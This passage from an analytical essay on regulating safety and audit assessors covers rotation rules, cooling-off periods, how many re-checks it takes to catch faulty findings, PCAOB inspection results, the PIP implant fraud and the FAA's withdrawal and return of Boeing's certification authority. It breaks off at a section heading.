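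*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) found less benefit in the United States. Using data from the US audit regulator, it found no evidence that audit quality declined the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner improved it. American audit firms prepare carefully for each change of partner, which may reduce both the harm and the benefit of rotation.

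Changing firms appears to be more disruptive. Italy required listed companies to change audit firms for decades before the EU did. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran et al., 2015) found that Italian companies' reported earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than later in the new firm's term. If a new firm needs three years to learn a large company's accounts, a rule that forces a change every three or four years would make each firm spend most or all of its term learning them.

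All three studies used indirect measures of audit quality, such as corrections or patterns in reported earnings, because nobody repeated the audits. They also cover only financial accounts, which a new auditor can compare with earlier years in a standard format. They support moderate terms more strongly than any particular number of years.

### Familiarity against lost knowledge

Factory audits are closer to safety assessment, and there the evidence for rotating individuals is somewhat better. Short and colleagues found that a team recorded 4% fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before, or about 0.3 fewer than the average of 6.5 per audit. They adjusted for the fact that factories tend to improve between audits. A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, or may look for the same problems as last time.

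Short and colleagues also found that more knowledgeable teams recorded more violations. Teams recorded more when their most experienced member had spent longer at the auditing company, although the gain levelled off. Each additional training course taken by the best-trained member was associated with another 0.14 violations. On these figures, replacing a returning auditor with a newcomer who has two fewer courses would cancel out nearly all the benefit of rotation. A regulator that introduces rotation should therefore check that the replacements are equally well trained.

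Rotation also does little to make assessors independent if the company still chooses the next one. Gujarat limited firms to three years with a plant long before the experiment, but their reports were still unreliable. A firm that had to leave one plant could find work at another, and a reputation for leniency helped. Anyone inspecting a scheme therefore needs to know who picks the successor before accepting a rotation rule as proof of independence.

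A single fixed term is often better than a renewable one of the same length. An assessor who cannot be reappointed has no next contract to protect, and if the company cannot end the term early, it has no easy way to punish the assessor for being strict. The Italian evidence on auditors in their first and second terms supports this. The regulator should keep the power to remove an incompetent assessor during the term.

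An assessor's term should depend on how long it takes to learn the product. Measuring a plant's emissions takes about a day, and a new auditor can do it as well as the old one. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor first has to learn a client's books. Certifying the 737 MAX took five years, and changing assessors partway through would have made it easier to lose track of a design change. For long projects, rotation should happen between projects.

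Rotating the individuals but keeping the organisation is a reasonable compromise when knowledge is hard to replace. Under the EU's medical device regulation, a notified body's lead auditor may not, as a general rule, lead or attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Colleagues can pass on what they know, and the new auditor still brings a fresh view. But the notified body keeps its commercial interest in the client, so this kind of rotation is much better at limiting the influence of personal ties than of financial pressure.

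Good handover records reduce the loss of knowledge under any of these rules. The departing assessor should leave the test data, a list of unresolved doubts and the reasons for any close decisions. The successor should form a first opinion on the most important questions before reading the old conclusions, because otherwise the new assessment may be little more than a review of the predecessor's reasoning.

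### Cooling-off periods

A fixed term removes the hope of another contract, but an assessor may still hope for a job with the company. Companies often recruit their assessors, who already know the product and the rules. An engineer who expects to apply next year may be reluctant to upset a future employer. A cooling-off period delays the job, which makes it less valuable as a reward.

In the United States, an audit firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. If someone moves too early, the company loses its auditor and the firm loses a client, so the firm has a good reason to enforce the rule on its own staff. EU law instead restricts the individual. A partner who led the audit of a listed company, bank or insurer must wait two years before taking a key management post there.

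People also move from companies to assessors, where they might assess their own earlier work or that of their friends. A waiting period can be narrower in this case, barring new recruits only from their former employer's products for a year or two. Unlike a complete ban, this lets them start on other companies' products at once, so the assessor benefits immediately from their recent industry experience.

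A company can get around a cooling-off period by promising a job two years ahead or by offering consulting work that the rule does not mention, so the rule should cover paid advice as well as employment. Long bans also make assessment a less attractive career, and good engineers may decide against it. If a specialty has only three possible employers and an assessor has worked on the products of all three, a general ban could leave the assessor without suitable work for two years.

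It makes sense to require the longest wait when senior staff want to join the company they most recently assessed, and to pay them for part of that wait if their specialty is very small. Everyone else should at least have to report job talks with a client as soon as the talks begin and step back from that client's work. The regulator can also use these reports to decide which recent findings to re-check.

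### Rules for many assessors and for few

Most of these rules depend on how many assessors are available. As a simple test, there are enough if the regulator could drop any one of them and still get every assessment done on time. The regulator should count only those qualified for the specific product, since a field can have dozens of assessors but only two who understand a particular implant.

| Decision | Many qualified assessors | Few qualified assessors |
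|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | A random draw from those qualified for the class of product, with reserves in a fixed order | The regulator, by expertise and conflicts of interest, or from a company shortlist that it can reject |
| Who pays | A central pool, at a fee that covers proper work | A levy on the industry, which keeps specialists employed between assessments |
| How long an assessor stays | A single fixed term for the whole firm, long enough to learn the product | The firm stays, but the lead assessor and part of the team change between projects |
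| Moves between assessor and company | A wait of one or two years before joining a company whose product the person assessed | A wait for senior posts at the company most recently assessed; for others, early reporting of job talks and no further work on that company |
| What to add | Random re-checks, with a bonus for accuracy where the results are measurable | Re-checks by the regulator's own staff or a foreign assessor, and money to train new assessors |

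A regulator with few assessors has to accept more familiarity between assessors and companies, and should spend more on checking the assessors' work. Random assignment offers little protection when there are only two assessors, because a company can keep on good terms with both. If there is only one, the regulator should consider making the most important findings itself until a second is ready. As new assessors qualify, the scheme can move towards the rules suited to a large pool, but the regulator should stop companies from choosing their own assessors before it adds many competing ones.

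## Re-checking a sample of the work

Even a well-chosen and properly paid assessor can get a finding wrong, and unless somebody repeats part of the work, the regulator may not learn of the error until there is an accident. Regulators rarely have the resources to repeat everything, so they have to decide how many findings to check and which ones.

A regulator can use re-checks to find and correct faults, to estimate how common faults are, or to deter assessors from making false findings. Each purpose calls for a different sample. To find as many faults as possible, the regulator should check work where it expects them, such as difficult work or work by assessors with poor records. That sample would exaggerate how common faults are, so to estimate the rate the regulator needs a random sample, usually a large one. Deterrence can work with fewer checks, provided that assessors know about them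 and cannot predict them, and that the regulator sometimes checks every type of work.

### How many checks it takes to find a fault

If a share *p* of findings is faulty and the regulator picks one at random, the chance of picking a sound one is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* checks all land on sound findings is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one fault is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

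If 5% of findings are faulty, ten random checks have a 40% chance of catching at least one fault, and 59 have a 95% chance. If only 1% are faulty, the regulator needs 299 checks for the same 95% chance. The total number of findings hardly matters once it is large, so 59 checks work about as well for 400,000 findings as for 10,000.

A small batch needs slightly fewer checks than a large one, because each sound finding the regulator rules out raises the share of faulty ones among the rest. In a batch of 200 with 10 faulty, 51 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one. Each of the FAA's 2,320 medical designees carries out roughly 200 pilot medical examinations a year. To check all the designees this thoroughly, the agency would have to repeat about 118,000 examinations a year, more than a quarter of the total. It would be less work to repeat a few for each designee and go back for more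 where the first few look bad.

If the regulator checks 59 randomly chosen findings and finds no faults, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of all findings are faulty, but it cannot conclude that none are. A sample of 59 is also too small to estimate the fault rate precisely. If the true rate is 5%, the sample would contain about three faults on average but could easily contain one or five. Estimating that rate to within two percentage points either way would take about 460 checks.

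### Sampling inside large assessments

These numbers don't help a regulator that receives six assessments a year. If one of the six is faulty and the regulator re-checks two, it has a one in three chance of choosing the faulty one. Even re-checking five would miss it one time in six. When assessments are few and large, the regulator has to sample the separate findings within each one, which may number in the hundreds or thousands.

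The regulator should check every one of those findings where an error could be catastrophic, and a random sample of the rest. A purely random sample could miss the findings that matter most. The 737 MAX had 91 certification plans, and a random draw of ten would have had an 11% chance of including the plan for the stabiliser, the surface that MCAS moved.

The random part of the sample should also include work by everyone who made findings. The formula applies when faults are scattered, but one careless or pressured engineer may have made most of them. If all the faults in an assessment come from one of 20 unit members and the regulator samples the work of only five, it has a 75% chance of missing every fault, however many findings it checks from each of the five.

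Some faults are visible only when several findings are read together. Boeing's description of MCAS was scattered among several documents, and a reviewer who checked only one of them could have found nothing wrong with it. At least one re-check in a large assessment should follow a single hazard through every document and team that dealt with it.

### When checks deter false findings

An assessor who is weighing up a false finding has a financial reason to stay honest if:

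chance of a check × chance that the check finds the fault × loss if caught > gain from the false finding

Suppose an outside assessor can keep a contract worth $20,000 by passing a product that should fail. The regulator re-checks one finding in ten, a check always exposes the fault, and being caught would cost the assessor $300,000 in fines and lost work. The expected loss from passing the product is 0.1 × 1 × $300,000, or $30,000, which is more than the contract is worth.

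If a check detects only half of faults, the expected loss drops to $15,000 and the false finding becomes profitable. The regulator could make it unprofitable again by checking more than 13.3% of findings, raising the loss above $400,000, or improving the check. A better check would also reduce the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one fault, which is 119 when each check misses half of faults and 59 when it misses none.

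False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they lead to penalties for honest assessors. If the check in the example detects half of the real faults but wrongly condemns 10% of sound findings, an honest assessor has an expected loss of $3,000, so honesty saves the assessor only $12,000. A regulator should confirm a bad result before penalising anyone.

The penalty should also grow with the number of false findings. In the example, an assessor who makes 20 of them gains $400,000, so a single $300,000 penalty would leave a profit even if the assessor were certain to be caught. But a regulator can raise penalties only so far, because a small firm can go bankrupt and leave most of a large fine unpaid.

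The calculation is harder for assessors inside a company. A unit member who passes a doubtful part may gain only relief from a manager's pressure, while the company gains an on-time delivery. If only the unit member is penalized, the company still has a reason to apply that pressure. Penalties also cannot deter honest mistakes, because the people making them do not know that anything is wrong.

### Random and targeted checks

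The Gujarat project's experiment with extra government inspections helps compare random with targeted checks. Recently retired staff of the state's pollution board made the extra visits to a randomly chosen half of the plants, but pollution there did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues at first attributed this to the several steps between an inspection and a penalty.

The final analysis, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), emphasised a different explanation. It suggested that the extra inspections had achieved little because they were random and so poorly targeted. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it suspected. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could receive ten. In simulations of different inspection rules, based on a model of the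 board's behaviour, inspections that the board assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

That is good evidence for targeting, but the factor of three comes from a simulation, not a direct comparison of two groups of plants. It also measures reductions in pollution, whereas a re-check of an assessor is meant to reveal whether a finding was right. Duflo and colleagues found that the board had poor information about how much each plant polluted, so targeting evidently helped despite that, and better information would presumably have helped more.

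Targeting fails when the regulator misjudges which items are most dangerous. During the certification of the 737 MAX, the FAA treated the engines, spoilers and landing gear as the high-risk items. Extra checks based on that list would have gone to those systems and not to MCAS. Assessors can also learn what attracts the regulator's attention. A firm that knows it counts as low-risk, like the plants that went a year without an inspection, has little reason to fear a re-check.

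Random checks reach assessors whom nobody suspects. They also let the regulator test its targeting. If targeted checks find faults no more often than random ones, the regulator's way of judging risk is useless and needs to change. A sensible scheme puts most of its effort into targeted checks, keeps a fixed share for random ones and records the two sets of results separately. No study here establishes the best split, but the regulator of American auditors provides a working example.

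### How the US audit regulator inspects audits

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 such companies, and otherwise at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine and which parts of each, and the firm has no say in either. According to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, they pick most audits because they see a higher risk of a serious misstatement. They consider economic trends, changes in a company's market value, and the past record of the firm and the partner in charge. They choose the rest at random, so that firms cannot be sure that any audit will escape inspection.

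According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors read the auditors' working papers for the chosen parts and interview the people who did the work. If something looks wrong, they discuss it with the firm and may look at more documents. If they are still concerned, they send a written comment, to which the firm can reply. The PCAOB then decides whether to include the problem in its report. The most serious category covers audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence for it. These are the audits that count towards a firm's deficiency rate.

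The PCAOB publishes the deficiencies it finds in a firm's audits without naming the audited companies. It keeps criticisms of the firm's quality-control system secret unless the firm fails to address them within 12 months. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix the problems, but in the meantime its clients cannot see flaws that might affect all of its audits.

In August 2026 the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections of the six largest audit firms. It reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four, which together audit about 80% of the American stock market by value. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reported deficiency rates of 5% at Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. The four firms' combined rate was 8%, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. The rates were much higher at the two smaller firms, Grant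 Thornton (33%) and BDO (34%).

### Why these are not population rates

At each of the Big Four firms, inspectors chose 48 of the 64 inspected audits for their risk and 12 at random. A specialist team picked the other four to study particular topics, such as work sent to offshore centres. Because most of the audits were chosen for their risk, it would be wrong to conclude that 8% of all the Big Four's audits are deficient. The table combines the counts in the PCAOB's reports on the four firms: *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026).

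| Inspection year | Deficient among audits chosen for risk | Deficient among all other audits | Deficient overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) | 59 of 230 (26%) |
| 2024 | 45 of 192 (23%) | 5 of 63 (8%) | 50 of 255 (20%) |
| 2025 | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |

Inspectors found deficiencies more often in the audits they had chosen for risk, so their targeting seems to work. For the same reason, the overall rate probably overstates how often they would find a deficiency in a typical audit.

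The random audits alone would be a fairer guide, but there are too few of them. The Big Four had 48 in 2025, and at most one was deficient, which is compatible with a true deficiency rate of nearly 10%. The problem is worse for a single firm. If 5% of its audits were deficient, a random sample of 12 would miss all of them more than half the time. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Grant Thornton LLP* (2026) lists nine deficient audits, all among the 20 chosen for risk. None of the five chosen at random was deficient, but that would happen about one time in eight even if a third of the firm's audits were deficient.

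Inspectors review only part of each audit, which pushes the deficiency rate down because they can miss deficiencies elsewhere in it. A deficiency means that the auditor had not done enough to know whether the company's accounts were right, not that the accounts were wrong. The PCAOB says it often cannot tell whether they were misstated, because its inspectors have no direct access to the company's books or managers.

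The PCAOB warns that its selection is not representative and that results may not be comparable between years or firms. The random share was partly meant to address this. Whitehouse (2015) reported that James Doty, then the board's chairman, had asked whether some random selection would allow better inferences about how widespread deficiencies were. A dozen randomly selected audits per firm make the selection somewhat less predictable, but they are far too few to show how widespread deficiencies are.

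### Better audits or softer inspections

The fall from 20% to 8% in one year could mean that the assessors got better or that the people checking them got more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) put the odds of such a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000. EY credited its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The post questioned whether all four firms had improved so much at once. It noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. The PCAOB had also published a staff study of the previous year's improvement but not of this one.

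The post suggests that firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings that inspectors had proposed, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a secret process. Its main evidence is that the four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The separate counts for risk-based and other audits show that the rate also fell sharply among the others, so the decline cannot be explained merely by inspectors getting worse at choosing risky audits. The counts cannot distinguish better auditing from softer inspection, since either would lower both rates.

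Earlier figures give some reason to be cautious about using the rate to measure audit quality. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, the Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022. Audit quality may have halved and then recovered, but it seems at least as likely that part of the swing came from changes in what inspectors looked at and how strictly they judged it.

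A regulator could settle such questions by keeping old files whose results it already knows and mixing a few, disguised, into the inspectors' work each year. If inspectors in 2025 passed files that inspectors had failed in 2023, the standard would have slipped. This would be harder for audits than for laboratory samples, since inspectors might recognise a large company, but an outside body could use the files of smaller companies.

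The PCAOB's new board wants to inspect a firm's whole system of quality control instead of deficiencies in specific audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Examining the system could reveal why the same faults recur. However, a firm can have excellent written procedures and still do poor audits, and only checks of actual audits can show that. If the board checks too few audits, it will lose its evidence that the system works and much of its power to deter bad work.

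### How re-checks fail

Advance notice can ruin a re-check. An assessor who knows which findings the regulator will examine can correct those and leave the rest, so the results look good and the remaining errors have no chance of being caught. The PCAOB has had this problem. The finance publication CFO reported that six KPMG auditors had improperly received advance information about inspections. Jeanette Franzel, then a member of the PCAOB's board, argued that random selection would make it harder for firms to predict and game the choice of audits. Random selection does make guessing harder, but it doesn't help if somebody leaks the list. The regulator should therefore draw the sample as late as possible and let few people see it.

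When checks follow a fixed schedule, the people being checked can predict them even if nobody tips them off. If FAA and Boeing inspectors take alternate weeks to sign off finished aircraft, the FAA can compare the two sets of results, but everyone at the factory knows in advance whose week it is.

Repeating the same method catches carelessness and fabricated results, but it misses any error built into the method. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds, and a second engineer who made the same assumption would have confirmed the first engineer's analysis. In the formula, the chance of detecting such an error is zero, so more checks of the same kind do not help. For some re-checks, the checker should use a different test, or start from the hazard and look for what the original method left out.

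A review of papers is weaker still, because the checker sees only what the assessor chose to record. The PCAOB's inspectors can tell whether an auditor's file contains enough evidence, but they would struggle to detect a convincing fabricated file. In Gujarat, by contrast, the people re-checking the auditors measured the same chimneys and drains themselves. Where the regulator can remeasure the product, it should do so for at least part of the sample.

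Checkers who see the first result may also defer to it. An engineer who reads a respected colleague's reasons for passing a design is likely to look for faults in that argument and may never consider a different one. A regulator can avoid this by giving checkers the raw evidence without the conclusion and having them record their own answer before comparing the two. These blind checks take more work, since the checker has to do the analysis from the beginning. The regulator could use them for a small share of the sample and compare the results with those of its ordinary checks. If blind checkers disagree with the assessor much more often than ordinary checkers do on similar work, the ordinary checkers are probably deferring.

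An assessor can weaken even a good check by disputing its result afterwards. Audit firms, for example, can respond to an inspector's concern in discussion and again in writing. They then have 30 days to challenge the draft report before the PCAOB's board, and can later ask the SEC for a review. These steps protect firms from mistaken criticism, but they give nobody outside the PCAOB a way to object when inspectors wrongly drop a finding. The process is confidential, so the public cannot compare the draft with the final report. Publishing how many findings inspectors proposed and how many remained in the final report would show how often findings are dropped, without identifying any company.

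A re-check can disagree with the assessor even when the assessor was not wrong, because measurements vary and two competent engineers can judge the same evidence differently. The regulator should decide before the check how large a difference counts as a fault. If the check finds a larger difference, a third person who knows neither answer should repeat the work before the regulator acts against the assessor.

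## Licensing assessors, withdrawing authority and giving it back

Re-checks protect the public only if the regulator can act on a bad result. The regulator can fine an assessor or supervise it more closely, but its strongest power is to decide who may make assessments.

### Accreditation, licensing and designation

Accreditation is a specialist body's confirmation that an assessor is competent to carry out particular tests or inspections. Laboratories, for example, usually seek accreditation against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. A licence is legal permission to do the work. American law, for example, bars a firm from auditing listed companies unless it has registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which can revoke the registration. Designation goes further by giving the assessor's findings legal effect. A regulator can combine the three, such as by licensing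 only accredited assessors and designating some of them.

| | Accreditation | Licence | Designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | An accreditation body, often a national one | A government or regulator | The authority that will rely on the findings |
| What the holder gains | Evidence of competence in listed methods | The right to offer the service | Findings that count in law |
| What the examiner looks at | Skills, equipment, methods and impartiality | Usually minimum qualifications and past conduct | All of these, and ties to the companies the holder will assess |
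| How long it lasts | Usually up to five years, with visits in between | From a year to indefinitely, depending on the law | Three years for Boeing's current ODA; no fixed end for an EU notified body, but yearly monitoring and periodic full reassessment |

An examiner has to check competence person by person, since a sound organisation can still appoint the wrong people. *When Boeing 787 Deliveries Resume, FAA Will Certify Each Plane Itself* (AviationPros, 2022) reports that the FAA told Boeing in November 2021 that the company had appointed engineers without the required expertise to oversee certification work. To judge independence, the examiner can check contracts, fee records and reporting lines. The best way to examine methods is to watch a real assessment or give the assessor a test item for which the examiner already knows the correct result. In laboratory proficiency tests, an organiser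 sends the same material to many laboratories and compares their results.

All of this shows whether an assessor is competent, but not whether it will report honestly when a client wants a pass. Gujarat's pollution board recertified its audit teams every two years, and the teams still made up readings.

An expiry date helps because the assessor must show that it deserves to keep its authority, rather than the regulator having to build a case for removing it. But short terms are expensive for both sides, and an assessor that might lose its authority next year has less reason to train specialists.

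### The implants that nobody tested

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company whose breast implants went to roughly 300,000 women or more worldwide. It filled most of the implants with a cheap gel made from industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel specified in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had assessed the company since 1997.

TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's quality system and its design documents, which described the correct gel. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. The company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted that staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never ordered tests on the implants or inspected the company's business records. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud at the factory in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually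 often. A court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

European law at the time allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits and test products, but did not require them to. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to inspect records, test devices or arrive unannounced, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. A French appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

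More expertise would probably not have exposed the fraud, because any competent laboratory could have analysed the gel if someone had sent it an implant. Another notified body following the same procedure would probably have missed the substitution too. The weakness was in the procedure's requirements, and examining an assessor's qualifications does not correct those.

### What the EU changed

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years and check samples of recent production. It also advised them to compare the quantity of critical raw material a manufacturer had bought with the number of products it had made. This comparison was aimed at PIP's method, since a company that buys too little medical gel for its output must be using something else.

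The 2017 medical device regulation made it compulsory for notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced, but only once every five years. During these visits, they must also test samples from the manufacturer or its production line. The long interval weakens deterrence, although a body can visit more often and must still carry out a scheduled audit every year.

The EU also changed how countries designate notified bodies. A certificate from any notified body is valid throughout the EU, so a lenient national authority can put patients across the EU at risk. Since 2013, experts from the Commission and other countries have joined the national authority in examining applicants. Under the 2017 regulation, this team normally has one expert from the Commission and two from countries other than the applicant's. They review the application, visit the applicant with the national authority and report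 any disagreement with that authority.

There were about 80 notified bodies for medical devices before the reforms and fewer than 60 by 2017. Some authorities withdrew or narrowed designations, and some bodies gave up the work. All those that wanted to continue then had to reapply under the new regulation, and 51 now hold a designation. The fall suggests that the joint assessments had an effect, but we cannot tell from it whether the remaining bodies catch more faults. The new round of applications also contributed to the bottleneck of 2021.

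### How Boeing lost and regained its authority

The FAA withdrew and later restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly.

The FAA took over airworthiness certification of the 737 MAX from Boeing on 26 November 2019, while the fleet was grounded after the two crashes. *FAA Will Take Over Final Approval of Boeing 737 Max Jets* (Levin and Johnsson, 2019) reported that the agency did so because Boeing had built up far more undelivered aircraft than ever before, a backlog the FAA had not considered when it delegated the work. One analyst expected 386 new aircraft in storage by the end of the year. The agency said it would keep the authority until Boeing had "fully functional quality control and verification processes", according to AIN's *FAA To Take Full Control of Max Airworthiness Certification*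 (2019).

In February 2022 the FAA did the same for the 787, after Boeing had found gaps between fuselage sections that exceeded its specifications. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA set three conditions, none of them numerical. Boeing's processes had to consistently produce aircraft that met the approved design, its deliveries had to be stable, and it needed a "robust plan" for repairing the aircraft in storage.

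The lack of numbers caused trouble in August 2023, when FAA officials asked to return the authority for both models. They had carried out more than 900 inspections, and the official who drafted the request had seen a steady improvement. But when the DOT Office of Inspector General analysed the same official's data on the 737, it found that the average number of problems per inspection had risen by nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023. Closer inspection could explain the rise, but it would not show an improvement. For the 787, the FAA had done only three inspections before the request. The agency told the auditors that it had criteria for returning authority, but could not produce them.

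Senior officials had not yet approved the request when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. The FAA kept the authority and limited Boeing's production of the model to 38 aircraft a month. It also agreed with the inspector general that it should set measurable criteria and promised to do so by 30 September 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

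On 29 September 2025, a day before that deadline, Boeing began issuing certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA. The FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and look for trends in quality. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) returned the remaining authority, effective 20 July. It said it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and its own over eight months. It did not say how many aircraft or findings there were, how serious the findings were, or how close the results had to be to count as comparable. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reported that the monthly production limit had meanwhile risen to 47.

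### What alternating weeks can show

Alternating weeks let the FAA observe the unit at work while keeping half of the job itself. Agency managers who wanted to return the authority pointed out that they could not tell whether Boeing's reforms had reduced pressure on unit members until those employees were doing final inspections again. They also considered final inspections the point where pressure was most likely, because the certificate is the last step before delivery.

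The comparison can also detect gross leniency. Inspectors had been finding several problems per aircraft, so if Boeing's unit had ignored most of them, its average would have fallen well below the FAA's within a few months. Similar averages are therefore some evidence that the unit was reporting ordinary faults.

They are weaker evidence than they sound, because the two sides inspected different aircraft. If both find ten faults per aircraft on average, each may still be missing faults that the other would have caught. The FAA also hasn't said whether its inspectors and Boeing's knew each other's results. Unit members who knew the agency's average would have known roughly how many findings to report. The factory could also have prepared more carefully for the FAA's weeks, which would have lowered the agency's count and made a lenient unit look normal. And during the trial, everyone at Boeing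 knew that the company's authority depended on the outcome, which is no longer the case.

Serious defects are a separate problem because they are rare. Suppose each side inspects 200 aircraft, and one aircraft in 100 has a serious defect that a careful inspector would find. The FAA would expect to find two. If Boeing's inspectors missed half of these defects, they would expect to find one. By chance, they would still find at least as many as the FAA about 39% of the time, so a regulator could easily conclude that the two were equally good.

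Some serious defects can also no longer be seen at the final inspection, as with the door plug's missing bolts. *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), by the US accident investigator NTSB, traced what happened at the factory in September 2023. Workers opened the plug so others could repair rivets, but nobody created the required record of its removal. Somebody later closed it without the four bolts that held it in place, and interior panels soon covered it. The quality inspector who signed off the related work checked the paperwork but did not look at the aircraft.

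*This Alaska Airlines Boeing lost its door plug in flight* (Ebrahimji) reports that the aircraft received its airworthiness certificate on 25 October. Only the FAA could issue certificates for the 737 MAX at that time, so the agency had certified an aircraft with four missing bolts. If Boeing's unit had been taking turns with the FAA to issue certificates that autumn, either would probably have passed the aircraft, and their findings would have been comparable.

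In a better trial, both sides would inspect some of the same aircraft without seeing each other's findings. The regulator could then estimate how many faults both had missed. If the FAA found 20 faults, Boeing found 18, and 12 of those were the same, the estimated total would be 20 × 18 ÷ 12, or 30. Between them they would have found 26, leaving about four undetected. The estimate assumes that each side's chance of finding a fault does not depend on whether the other found it. It would be too low if some faults were hard for everyone to see, and it would not count bolts missing behind a panel. To find those, the regulator needs inspections during assembly and records of the faults that airlines find after delivery.

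Even a perfect trial of final inspections would reveal little about how well Boeing's unit judges new designs. An inspector at the end of the production line checks whether an aircraft matches an approved design, while a unit member reviewing a design decides whether it is safe. MCAS was part of the 737 MAX's approved design, so its presence on a finished aircraft would have counted toward passing inspection. The July 2026 decision covered only airworthiness certificates, and the FAA would need separate evidence before delegating more design findings.

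### A ladder of sanctions

Withdrawing authority is one of several ways a regulator can respond to bad work. The regulator can rank these responses by severity, so that an assessor knows what will follow if it fails to improve.

| Step | What the regulator does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Requires the assessor to fix the fault and its cause, without a penalty | An honest, isolated mistake |
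| Formal warning | Records the violation and checks the assessor more often | The same kind of fault returns |
| Fine | Makes the assessor or its employer pay | Repeated or deliberate violations |
| Removal of a person | Ends one individual's authority | The problem lies with that person |
| Limit on business | Caps a manufacturer's output, or stops an outside assessor from taking new clients | Work is growing faster than quality allows |
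| Partial withdrawal | Takes back one function or product | Findings are unreliable in one area |
| Suspension | Stops all delegated work for a time | Interference or poor work runs through the organisation |
| Revocation | Ends the authority | Fraud, or failure to improve during a suspension |

A regulator should be able to skip the warning and impose a stronger sanction when an assessor has invented test results. The more common problem is that the regulator never moves beyond mild sanctions. FAA inspectors have to take stronger action when a violation recurs, but they could not easily find earlier cases in their computer system. They recorded 107 violations in inspection and testing at the 737 factory in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, and classed only three as systemic.

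Boeing's instructions for removing parts, which workers did not follow when they opened the door plug, had a similar history. The NTSB found that they came up in 16 compliance cases between 2018 and 2023. The FAA accepted the company's corrective actions, but the problems continued.

Escalating penalties too quickly can also do harm, because companies would disclose fewer violations if every disclosure brought a penalty. Boeing itself disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 violations that the FAA handled over those three years, under a programme that waives fines for companies that report promptly and fix the cause. A reasonable compromise is to waive the fine for a disclosed violation but still count the violation when deciding whether the next one is a repeat.

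### When nobody can take over

The FAA was able to take back the authority to issue 737 MAX and 787 certificates because it could do the work itself. In 2019 it had enough inspectors to keep up with Boeing's expected deliveries. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA had also issued some 787 certificates itself in the years before 2022 to keep its inspectors qualified.

The FAA has no such reserve for the other work Boeing's unit does. Suspending the whole ODA would delay even work on safety improvements. Airlines would wait longer for aircraft, and suppliers with no part in the violations would lose business. The FAA renewed the ODA for three years in May 2025, seven months after the inspector general called the agency's oversight of Boeing's production ineffective.

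European authorities face the same difficulty with notified bodies. When an authority withdraws a body's designation, the body's certificates generally stay valid for nine months, but only if another notified body takes responsibility for the devices and the national authority confirms that they are safe. If no other body has the capacity to take them on, hospitals may lose devices that work well.

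In financial auditing, one sanction was so severe that authorities were reluctant to repeat it. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms, collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with obstructing the investigation of its client Enron. When KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors settled with the firm, amid concern that another collapse would leave only three large auditors.

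These are reasonable grounds for hesitating, but an assessor that knows it is irreplaceable has less fear of losing its authority. The regulator can restore some of that fear by preparing a substitute before it needs one. It can do a small share of each type of work itself, arrange to borrow staff from a foreign authority, and require every assessor to keep files that a successor could use. Partial withdrawal then becomes practical, because the regulator has to replace only one function at a time.

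### Fixing the conditions for return

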